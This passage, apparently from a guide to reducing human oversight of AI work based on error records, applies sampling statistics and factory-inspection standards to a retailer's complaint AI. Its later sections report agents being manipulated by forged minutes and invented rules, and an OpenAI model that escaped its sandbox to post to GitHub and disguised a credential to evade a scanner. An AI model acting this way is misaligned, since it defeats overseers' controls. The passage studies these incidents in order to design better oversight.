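When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a process's true error rate were higher than 3/n, it would complete n cases without an error less than 5% of the time. This makes 3/n a 95% upper bound on the error rate, a formula known as the rule of three. The bound is the highest plausible rate, and the most likely rate may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls the rule very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. For example, a surgeon who has done an operation 60 times without a death could still have a death rate of 5%.

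To support a severe-error rate below 1 in 10,000, the retailer needs about 30,000 clean cases, or 30 days of complaints. But its log contains only the errors that reviewers noticed. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, 30,000 cases with no logged errors support an upper bound of only 3 ÷ (0.3 × 30,000), or about 1 in 3,000. The retailer would need 100 days without a logged error to support 1 in 10,000.

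Both figures assume that someone reads every case. If the retailer had already moved to sampling 20 cases a day after the fact, auditors would take 1,500 days to read 30,000. Most of the evidence for a promotion therefore has to come from the period before it.

### One error in the record

A record with one severe error still supports a bound, but a higher one. If the retailer expects m errors in a period, the chance of seeing no more than one is about e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m). This falls to 5% when m is 4.74, so 4.74 replaces the 3 in the rule of three. The table assumes that reviewers notice every error.

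| Severe errors in 30,000 cases | Number that replaces 3 | Upper bound on the rate | Cases needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1 in 6,300 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 1 in 3,900 | 77,500 |

The automation team will probably want to fix the cause and leave the error out of the count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is risky because an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. For example, if the retailer changes the AI's instructions to stop it confusing two customers with the same name, the AI might start rejecting genuine customers. The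 retailer should keep the error in the old record and start a new record from the date of the fix.

### Testing a published threshold

An engineer's essay published on tianpan.co in April 2026 gives an example of a promotion rule. For 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer, the agent must keep its error rate on write operations (those that change something) below 0.5%, have less than 3% of its actions overridden by people, and stay close to its usual pattern of behaviour.

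Even a perfect record of 500 operations only bounds the error rate at 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. The agent would need about 600 error-free operations to support a rate below 0.5%. The rule also allows two errors in 500, an observed rate of 0.4%, but the upper bound is then 1.26%. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, twice the limit, would have about a one in eight chance of passing.

The 30-day condition makes the rule much better for a busy process. The retailer handles 500 complaints in half a day, so it would have to wait until it had handled 30,000. If reviewers found 120 errors among them (0.4%), the upper bound would be about 0.47%, which is below the limit. The weakness remains for less frequent actions. If the AI edited ten help articles a day, it would reach 500 edits in 50 days, and the retailer would have only those 500 to judge it by.

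The essay offers its numbers as an illustration and says that the minimum sample depends on the error rate the company wants to test. It also recommends separate thresholds for different kinds of operation. A 0.5% threshold is far too lenient for severe errors, because it would allow the retailer's AI to make almost 150 of them in a month.

### Separate counts for severe errors

An overall error rate counts misspelling a name and wrongly assuring a customer that a cracked heater is safe as one error each. If the AI makes 300 errors in a month, nobody can tell from the total whether all were spelling mistakes or three put customers in danger.

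Factory inspectors deal with this by sorting faults into classes, with a very small limit for the most serious class and larger limits for less serious ones. ISO 2859-1 (ISO, 1999), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on sampling goods, describes the practice. The retailer could likewise allow 2% of replies to contain a minor mistake but require a severe-error rate below 1 in 10,000.

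It also has to count only cases in which that severe error could have happened. Thousands of correct parcel replies provide almost no evidence about whether the AI gives safe advice on heaters. The next table uses the retailer's daily numbers for three kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | Replies a day | Days to reach 1 in 10,000 if reviewers catch every error | Days if they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
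| Policy or money | 570 | 53 | 175 |
| Parcel location | 400 | 75 | 250 |
| Injury or product safety | 30 | 1,000 | 3,333 |

If 30% of errors are noticed, the injury replies would need about nine years without a noticed error to qualify for a lower tier. A quarter with no noticed errors would include only 2,700 injury replies, which supports an error rate of 1 in 900 at best. The retailer therefore couldn't justify a lower tier for these replies on its record any time soon, even if they had no permanent floor.

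The retailer shouldn't divide its record more finely than it needs to, though. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimistic estimates compound when people combine several results. Suppose the retailer checks 30,000 cases for five kinds of severe error and finds none. The rule gives each kind a bound of 1 in 10,000, and adding the five bounds gives 1 in 2,000. But the 30,000 cases contained no severe error of any kind, so the bound for all five together is still 1 in 10,000.

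### Similar cases

Under the rule of three, each case counts as new evidence. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) set out the assumptions behind this in a paper on factory inspection. They say a production process is in "statistical control" if every item has the same chance of being defective, independently of the others.

Complaints often aren't independent. Suppose the 30,000 complaints fall into 300 groups of 100, and the complaints in each group concern the same fault in the same product. If the AI always handles the complaints in a group alike, the retailer has tested it on only 300 problems, and the bound is 1% rather than the apparent 0.01%.

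Usually the AI's answers within a group will be similar without being identical. A common approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between errors in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 30,000 complaints are worth about 5,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,700.

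The retailer can't measure this correlation from a record with no severe errors, but it can check whether minor mistakes cluster by product, carrier or day and use that as a rough guide. Waiting for a wider variety of cases may help more than waiting for a larger number. A November without severe errors is little evidence about January, when customers return Christmas presents, many without receipts.

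### Checking until the target is met

A team that wants a lower tier may check the results every month and apply as soon as they are good enough. This gives a bad AI many chances to pass. If its severe-error rate is 1 in 10,000, a month of 30,000 cases has a 5% chance of containing no severe errors. The chance of at least one such month in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Comparing many kinds of work has the same effect. If ten kinds of work each had this error rate and monthly volume, there would be a 40% chance that at least one had no severe errors in a given month.

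Restarting the count after each error makes this worse. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, a review of factory inspection methods, gives a formula for how many cases it takes on average to get i clean ones in a row:

average number of cases = (1 − qⁱ) ÷ (p × qⁱ), where q = 1 − p

An AI that gets 1% of its cases wrong has only a 0.7% chance of handling 500 cases chosen in advance without an error. But if the team may restart the count after every error, the AI will reach 500 correct cases in a row after about 15,000 cases on average, which takes 15 days at 1,000 complaints a day. That run would look like good evidence to anyone who didn't know about the earlier failed attempts.

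A sequential test lets the retailer look as often as it likes without this problem. The retailer begins by choosing two rates: a bad one that it doesn't want to promote, say 1 in 10,000, and a good one that it hopes the AI achieves, say 1 in 50,000. It then keeps a running score, which measures how much better the good rate explains the record than the bad one does:

- The score starts at 1.
- Each clean case multiplies it by 0.99998 ÷ 0.9999, or about 1.00008.
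- Each severe error multiplies it by 0.00002 ÷ 0.0001, or 0.2.
- The retailer can promote the AI when the score reaches 20.

If the true error rate is 1 in 10,000 or worse, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times the retailer checks. This is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Engineers soon applied such methods to production lines. *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) presents one prepared for the US Office of Naval Research.

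With no errors, the score reaches 20 after about 37,400 cases, so being able to check it every day adds about a week compared with a fixed test of 30,000 cases. One severe error raises the requirement to about 57,600 cases, and two raise it to 77,700. An AI that really has the good rate would need about 63 days on average, because it will sometimes make an error during the test. The score must include every case from a start date that the retailer sets beforehand. If the retailer restarts the test after each fix, a bad AI gets another 5% chance of passing each time.

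The test still requires independent cases, and it counts only the errors that reviewers notice. If reviewers caught 30% of errors, the retailer would need more than three times as many cases.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories faced a similar problem long before companies used AI. Inspecting every item was expensive, and inspecting only a few could let a fault through. In 1943, Harold Dodge published a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, gives the steps:

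1. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row, i, have no defect.
2. The inspector then checks only a fraction, f, of the items.
3. When one of these has a defect, the inspector returns to checking every item.

Suppose the retailer uses this plan, requires 200 correct replies in a row, and then samples 5%. Dodge's formulas, which Hryniewicz sets out, give these long-run results if reviewers catch and correct every error in the replies they check.

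| AI's true error rate | Replies that people check | Replies that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.72% |
| 1.25% | 39% | 0.76% |
| 2% | 75% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 99.9% | Less than 0.01% |

If the AI's error rate is constant, no more than about 0.76% of replies go out wrong on average, whatever that rate is. The share is highest for an AI of middling quality, which reaches sampling fairly often and makes enough errors there to do some harm. A very good AI makes few errors, and a very bad one spends nearly all its time under full review.

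Two hundred replies without an error only put an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate, so they would be weak evidence for a permanent move to a lower tier. Dodge's plan can accept such a short record because it ends the lighter oversight as soon as a sampled item is wrong. The retailer could use the plan for minor mistakes in parcel replies, where the average error rate matters most. An acceptable average is not enough where a single wrong reply could lead to a fire.

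The plan is also hard to staff. Hryniewicz considers the immediate return to full inspection its weakest point, because frequent changes cause organisational problems. Reviewing all 400 of the retailer's daily parcel replies would take about 20 hours, compared with one hour under 5% sampling, and the retailer couldn't find another 19 hours of reviewers' time at short notice. Dodge and Torrey later proposed a version that returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. A further version also checks the next four items after a defect, in case the process has suddenly got worse. Lieberman and Solomon added several levels of sampling, so that inspection falls in stages as the record improves.

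Belyaev's 1975 version makes it harder to pass by luck. Each error during full inspection adds i to the number of clean items still required, instead of restarting the count. If the error rate times i is 1 or more, the process eventually enters full inspection and never leaves. With i set at 200, that would happen to an AI with an error rate of 0.5% or higher, whereas under Dodge's original plan an AI with a 1% error rate would move to sampling after about 650 cases on average.

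### The switching rules in ISO 2859-1

ISO 2859-1 is for goods that arrive in batches, called lots. An inspector samples each lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of faulty items in the sample. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) explains that the standard descends from a US military one, MIL-STD 105. ISO 2859-1 has three main levels of inspection, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows when to move between them.

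| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | A score based on recent results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails |
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to no sampling at all | Five lots fail during tightened inspection |

The retailer could treat each day's parcel replies as a lot. One failed day would end reduced inspection, and a second within five days could lead to tightened inspection. After five failures under tightened inspection, people would approve every reply instead of checking samples until the team had improved the process.

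ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition, makes stricter inspection automatic when quality falls. It offers lighter inspection as an incentive for consistently good quality, but a "responsible authority" decides whether to allow it. Suppliers of AI software now recommend a similar approach, with slow promotion and immediate demotion. The new edition also allows inspectors to skip randomly chosen lots, but only after the producer and the product have qualified. According to Vandenbemden, "supplier" in the revised switching rules includes internal suppliers, so the retailer's automation team could count as one.

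In the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's restatement of the rules, only a lot's first inspection counts towards these switches. The automation team therefore shouldn't be able to correct a failed day's replies and then record the day as a pass.

ISO's 1999 edition warns that reduced inspection is worse at distinguishing good lots from bad ones. The acceptance quality limit in the standard's title is the worst average quality that the buyer will tolerate over a series of lots. A single lot at this limit has a fairly high chance of passing. That may be acceptable for misspelt names, but it makes the limit a poor guide for severe errors.

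### Where the factory assumptions fail

ISO says its standard can also apply to records and administrative procedures, so it can cover the retailer's complaints. But the calculations behind both methods depend on conditions that an AI process may not meet.

Continuous sampling plans normally assume that inspectors find every defect they look at. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, an AI that gets 2% of replies wrong would spend most of its time under sampling rather than full review in Dodge's plan. About 1.9% of replies would go out wrong, compared with 0.5% if reviewers caught everything. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling of a Stream*, a later standard that includes Dodge's plan, addresses this with "checking inspection", in which the supplier samples already inspected items to find out how well the inspectors are working. The retailer's independent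 audit of approved cases would serve the same purpose.

Dodge also assumed a constant error rate. Lieberman calculated the worst possible result without that assumption as (1 − f) ÷ (1 + i × f). For the retailer's plan, this would raise the limit on the share of replies sent with errors from 0.76% to 8.6%. Hryniewicz reports the common criticism that this result is hardly realistic, because it would require an "evil demon" who knows when the inspector is sampling and makes the process fail only then.

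The demon is less far-fetched at the retailer, where customers can share which false claims get paid and send more of them once they notice that refunds are quicker. An AI might also behave differently if it could tell whether a person was going to read its reply. The retailer can reduce both risks by choosing the sample at random after the AI has finished and by keeping the current sampling rate secret.

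A factory can often hold or retrieve goods after it finds a defect. In one version of Dodge's plan, the inspector checks the whole group of items from which a faulty sample came. But by the time an auditor at the retailer finds a wrong reply, customers have already received the other replies. The retailer can still check the neighbouring cases and send corrections, or hold non-urgent replies for an hour while someone reads a sample.

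ISO 2859-1 also applies to one producer using one production process, and inspectors must treat different processes separately. It is harder to decide whether an AI is still the same process after a model update than to tell whether a factory has replaced a machine.

### What software can show by not failing

Engineers who build software for aircraft and power plants have long debated how much a period without failures can show. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple result for someone who starts with no other knowledge of the software and assumes a constant failure rate:

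chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time it has already run without a failure. After 1,000 hours of perfect operation, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will be perfect too.

For the retailer's 30 clean days, the formula gives a 97% chance that tomorrow will be clean, a 50% chance that all of the next 30 days will be, and an 8% chance that the whole next year will be. The retailer should therefore expect severe errors after a promotion even if it has seen none before, and decide in advance what it will do for the customers affected.

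Longer testing helps, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system, during which engineers removed faults as they found them. By the 130th failure, the system had run for almost 12 times as long as at the 40th, but the estimated average time to the next failure was less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

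For the most dangerous uses, the amount of testing required is impossible. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Without other evidence, engineers would need a billion failure-free hours, or over 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a level low enough for systems such as aircraft electronics. IEC 61508, an international standard on safety-related systems, has a table of how many failure-free hours or uses would qualify existing software for each safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the table is in an informative annex, so it doesn't set a requirement.

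The retailer can reasonably test for an error rate of 1 in 10,000. If it wanted a rate of 1 in a million for an error that could injure someone, it would need three million error-free cases, which would take over eight years to collect even if every complaint counted.

Other evidence can justify more confidence than the record alone, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that it needs a scientific basis. One argument they consider is that a method has always worked before. If it has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing was known about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A retailer that had promoted eight kinds of work without trouble could therefore put the chance of success for a ninth at 90%, and only if the ninth was similar to the others. They also find that simple designs justify more confidence, though simplicity helps less in software than in other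 engineering. An engineer can read and test a short rule in the payment system that rejects any refund above $100, so the rule is better evidence that the AI won't refund $5,000 than a month without such a refund.

### How long sampling takes to find a fault

After a promotion, the retailer needs to know how quickly it would notice that the AI had become worse. Suppose the AI starts making one severe error a day, and auditors check a random 5% of cases. Each error has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, so the first sampled error takes 20 days on average. In general,

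average delay in days = 1 ÷ (errors a day × share sampled × catch rate)

| Errors a day | 2% sample | 5% sample | 5% sample, auditors catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 days | 20 days | 67 days |
| 5 | 10 days | 4 days | 13 days |
| 20 | 2.5 days | 1 day | 3.3 days |

The first two columns assume that auditors notice every error in their sample. Even then, the delay can be much longer than average. With one error a day and a 5% sample, auditors have an even chance of finding one within 14 days, but also a 5% chance of finding none in 60.

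Auditors find a fault sooner when it causes frequent errors, but just as many customers are affected by then. With a 5% sample, the AI makes an average of 20 errors by the time auditors see one, whether that takes a day or three weeks. Those errors do $800 of harm in total at $40 each, or $100,000 at $5,000 each. The retailer should set the sampling rate according to how much harm an error can do.

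A faster trigger won't help if audits rarely find errors. The essay on tianpan.co suggests automatic demotion when the error rate exceeds 5% over an hour. With a 5% sample, auditors check about two cases an hour, so any error they find would set off the trigger. But the retailer would still wait 20 days on average for them to find the first error.

Dodge suggested choosing the sampling rate by the risk of missing a sudden decline. The chance that auditors sample none of the errors among N cases is (1 − f × p)ᴺ. If a fault causes one error a day, the retailer has to sample about 43% of cases to have a 95% chance of finding it within a week. That takes over 21 hours of staff time a day, so the retailer would do better to concentrate on the cases where severe errors are most likely. If half the wrong payments involve customers who have recently changed their card or address, and there are 100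 such refunds a day, checking all of them would take five hours a day and find the first error in about two days.

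## Whether a record holds for new users, tasks and models

In its calculations, the retailer assumes that next month's cases will resemble past ones. That is reasonable only while the AI, its work and the people it deals with stay roughly the same, and companies often reduce oversight just as they change one of these. For example, a company may try an AI with its own staff, like the results and open it to customers, or it may replace the model because the vendor has released a better one.

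### From staff to customers

Suppose a retailer lets its shop staff ask the AI about the returns policy, and a few months later puts the same AI on its website. Staff know the product names and the terms of the policy, so most of their questions are clear. Customers leave out order numbers, mix up two purchases and describe situations that nobody at the company has thought of. A few also try to mislead the AI, which employees have little reason to do.

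| Kind of question | AI's error rate | Share of staff questions | Share of customer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2% | 95% | 70% |
| Unclear or incomplete | 4% | 5% | 25% |
| Deliberately misleading | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **0.39%** | **2.64%** |

The AI answers each kind of question exactly as well on the website as it did in the shops, but its overall error rate is almost seven times as high. The retailer could have predicted part of the increase by measuring the error rates for clear and unclear questions separately and applying them to the customers' mix of questions, which gives an error rate of at least 1.14%. It could not have predicted the rest, because the staff record contains no misleading questions.

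Customers are also less able to correct a mistake. An employee who reads that the return period is 60 days may remember that it is 30, or ask a colleague. A customer will probably believe the answer and send the parcel back too late. If staff notice 80% of wrong answers before acting on them and customers notice 20%, the number of wrong answers that people act on rises from about 8 in 10,000 to about 211 in 10,000.

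No standard method exists for applying a record from one group of users to another. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), drew on 87 papers and three workshops with over 250 participants. One participant said that whether the users are children, doctors or office staff "changes the stakes". Another asked how to validate a model in one setting and then use it in another, which the report lists as an open question.

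An AI that drafts replies to real complaints already receives customers' questions, including vague and dishonest ones, even though an employee sends the replies. Its record on this internal work therefore covers much more of what it would meet in customer-facing work than a record of answering staff would.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which they nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

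Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and they tried from the start to make the agent misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances. But employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and, for a time, told people to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models and showed the agent what each item had cost. It also made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second agent as its manager. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic partly credits better instructions and procedures, but adds that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. A record can therefore improve partly because users have lost interest in cheating.

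Employees who tried something new could still get the agents to make mistakes. For example, both agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When Anthropic noticed that its staff were testing the agent less, it let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test it.

Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025, republished by To Vima) describes the three weeks she looked after the newspaper's machine. The agent, which ran on the older model, kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it to act as a Soviet vending machine, until it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and the agent cut every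 price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, the newspaper switched to the newer version with the manager agent, which at first refused requests for lower prices. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the manager's authority and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

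The number of users, their intentions and the length of the conversations all changed at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the change in behaviour. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its instructions as its context filled up. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the models it offers to the public. The journalists knew they were testing a machine, whereas most of the retailer's customers only want their parcel. Still, the older version's good behaviour with a handful of colleagues was a poor guide to how it would behave with 70 people at the same newspaper.

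The 140 messages are a warning for the retailer, because a dishonest customer has to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of misleading the AI, a customer who made 140 attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. A record that counts messages would still show the AI resisting 99% of attempts. The retailer should count whole conversations instead, and limit how often one customer can reopen the same refund request.

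### Whether "internal" is a real boundary

An internal tool can reach outsiders even if nobody decides to open it to them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods and tried in limited internal use. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub.

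The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Earlier models had given up when the same sandbox blocked them, so its good record depended partly on how easily they gave up.

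In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in their internal evaluations had reached the systems of real organisations.

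"Internal" describes the people a company intends a tool for. It limits who can be harmed only if software keeps the tool from reaching anyone else and somebody has tested that software with the current model. If the retailer's note-writing AI uses a login that can also send e-mail, it could reach people outside the company, so the retailer's tests of forbidden actions should cover its internal tools too.

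### How OpenAI restored access

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after these incidents. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, whereas many earlier controls judged one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

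OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

These replays are reasonable evidence that the safeguards would stop the kinds of incident OpenAI already knew about. They are weaker evidence about new kinds, because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to those known incidents. The model also didn't always attempt the same thing in a replay as it had the first time. OpenAI assigned the severity ratings itself, and one of the missed actions it rated low-severity was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command did no damage only because it happened to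 time out.

OpenAI did not disclose how many incidents occurred, how many cases it replayed, what share of the unwanted actions the monitor caught or how often the monitor raised a false alarm. It also did not say how long the pause lasted or how much work the model had done since, and it reported no outside check. The number of replays matters because, even if there were 30 and none led to a serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 10%.

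If the retailer itself paused access, it could require its automation team to provide these figures before restoring it. It could also withhold a few of the incidents from the people who design the new safeguards, and use those incidents only for the final test.

### Changes that void a record

In the draft by Hsu and colleagues, an Agent Reliability Profile has an expiry date and an invalidation list, which sets out the changes that end it early. These ordinarily include:

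- use in a new domain;
- permission for a type of action with greater consequences;
- removal of a critical control;
- new access, or a change of owner;
- new ways for agents to delegate work to one another;
- a change to the model, or to the software around it, that could alter the behaviour someone tested.

One example in the draft is a coding agent that works on a financial institution's internal software. Its Profile lasts a month at most, and the institution has to assess the agent separately before using it on customer-facing systems, even if the agent has a perfect internal record.

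The retailer needs its own version of the list, which should state how much of the record each change affects.

| Change | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Every error rate starts again |
| The retailer connects a tool that reschedules deliveries | The record starts again for each step that can use the tool |
| The refund cap rises from $100 to $250 | Refunds up to $100 keep their record, and larger ones start a new one |
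| The retailer opens in another country | Existing customers keep their record, and the new country starts its own |
| The approval screen stops showing the original ticket | The reviewers' catch rate is unknown again, so later correction rates aren't comparable with earlier ones |
| Someone corrects a typing error in the AI's instructions | Probably nothing, but a short test can confirm it |

Some of what the retailer has learned still applies when it changes models. The payment system will reject a refund above the cap whichever model requests it. The mix of complaints stays the same, and the old model's mistakes make good test cases for the new one. However, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors if the new model's are harder to spot.

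### Changes nobody announces

The retailer may not know that something has changed. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues had trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and telling when a model had become stale. Detecting a stale model is hard partly because the correct answers needed to check its output after deployment often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist.

As a simple precaution, the retailer can store the model's version number with every reply and run the same 200 old complaints through the AI each night. A sudden shift in its answers could reveal an update that the vendor didn't announce. Because the test reuses old complaints, it can't detect a change in the customers. To detect that, the retailer has to track incoming complaints, for instance how many mention a new product or ask for compensation.

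Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes of worse results. If the AI has deteriorated, the retailer should return to closer oversight. If the people the AI learned from have changed how they work, the retailer should teach it the new practice. If the company has changed how it scores the output, the retailer should rescore the old results. It should also check the individual scores as well as the average. In Weber and Taneja's pilot, the mean score fell only slightly when the topics changed, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was just 0.770.

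### How strict the rule should be

If every model update voids the record and the vendor updates the model every three months, no record can cover more than about 90 days. Work with few cases, such as the injury replies, would never build up enough evidence for a lower tier. The retailer might also keep an outdated model with known faults because it would lose the lower tier by switching to a better one. But if the retailer lets the record stand after most updates, it is relying on the results of a model it no longer uses.

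Hsu and colleagues want to separate changes that void a Profile from those that need only a partial retest, but they leave open which changes belong in which group. They also mention the opposite approach, in which a Profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it on fresh evidence. This would catch unannounced changes too, though renewal could become automatic, as approval can when reviewers are tired. Rao and colleagues say the field has not settled the criteria for a new evaluation.

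The retailer could decide how much to retest based on the possible harm. After a minor update to the AI, the retailer might let replies about parcels keep their oversight tier if the AI passes a test on several hundred old complaints. Passing that test would not be enough for replies that tell customers a product is safe.

One update can also affect many processes. Under Hsu and colleagues' draft, a material change to a shared platform voids the Profile of every agent a company has built on it. If the retailer used the same model for complaints, invoices and stock orders, an update could send all three back to closer oversight on the same day and leave each with too few reviewers. The retailer would do better to update one process at a time, starting with the one where mistakes do the least harm.

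### Staged re-entry

After a change, the retailer can bring the AI back in stages, much as Weber and Taneja introduce a new skill, so that a new fault affects as few customers as possible.

The changed AI first runs in parallel. It writes replies to live complaints, but the system doesn't send them, and reviewers compare them with the replies customers actually get. This puts no customer at risk, and a busy process produces thousands of comparisons in a fortnight. But a parallel run can't show how the AI responds when a customer argues with its replies. It would have missed the failure of the AI running the newspaper's vending machine, which gave in during long exchanges.

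Before any customer sees a reply, the retailer should therefore have people spend several hours trying to persuade the AI to do things it shouldn't. These people should not have tested it before, since Anthropic's experience suggests that regular testers lose interest.

The AI then handles a small share of real cases, which software picks at random so that the team can't choose easy ones. At 5% of the 400 daily parcel replies, the AI sends 20 a day, and a person can read all of them within the hour. If the new configuration gets 10% wrong, two customers a day receive a wrong reply, compared with 40 if the retailer switched everything at once.

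Two weeks at this level produce 280 replies. If a fault affects one reply in 100, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 280 will contain it. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 24%. A small share is therefore good for finding common faults, but it can't justify a lower tier for rare and severe ones. To justify that, the retailer has to raise the share in steps and build up a full record, counting from the new configuration's first reply.

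### The complaints process after two changes

Suppose the AI has drafted parcel replies for three months, and employees have checked and sent them, correcting 1.8% of 36,000 drafts. The retailer now wants the AI to send these replies itself. In Hsu and colleagues' classification, the AI would move from drafting for a person to communicating outside the organisation. That change is enough to void a Profile.

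The drafting record is still useful because the drafts answered real complaints. But employees corrected 648 of those drafts, and if every correction fixed an error, all 648 would have reached customers as wrong replies without that review. The record also doesn't cover faults that can arise only in sending, such as a reply that goes to the wrong customer or is sent twice. The retailer can also learn little from it about customers who answer back within seconds and keep trying.

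A month after the retailer begins the change, the vendor releases a new model. The retailer wants to use it, and the vendor keeps the old one available for a few more weeks.

| Days | What the AI does | What people do | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | The old model prepares each reply and its recipient, but the system doesn't send it | Send the replies as before and compare | 5,600 replies without effect |
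| 15–30 | The old model sends 5% of the replies | Read those 20 the same day and approve the other 380 first | 320 replies with effect |
| 31–44 | The old model continues with its 5%, and the new one runs in parallel | As before, and compare the two models | 5,600 pairs of replies |
| 45–58 | The new model sends 5% | Read those 20 the same day and approve the other 380 first | 280 replies with effect |
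| From 59 | The new model's share rises in steps | Read a falling share of the replies | A full record for the new model |

The old model's 320 replies don't count towards the new model's record, but they show that the connection to the mail system works, so the retailer doesn't need to test that part as thoroughly again.

Comparing the two models takes less work than it seems, because reviewers can concentrate on the replies where the models disagree. Suppose they differ in substance on 150 of the 5,600 complaints. Reviewers find that only the old model was wrong in 90, only the new one in 50, and both in 10. Reading these takes seven and a half hours, compared with 280 hours for every pair. The new model's error rate is lower by

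(90 − 50) ÷ 5,600 = 0.7 percentage points

with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.1. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the replies on which the models agree, as both can make the same mistake.

The new model is better on average, but that doesn't settle whether the retailer should use it. Suppose 12 of its 50 errors promise customers compensation that the retailer doesn't offer, which the old model never did. The retailer could have software hold any parcel reply that mentions money until a person has read it. This changes the configuration again, but it can only hold replies back, so a few more days of parallel running should be enough to test it.

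If the vendor had withdrawn the old model on day 31, the retailer couldn't have compared the two models on the same new complaints. It would have had to run the new model on stored complaints and compare the results with the replies reviewers had approved, which may contain errors they missed. A few weeks' overlap between models is therefore worth asking for in the vendor's contract.
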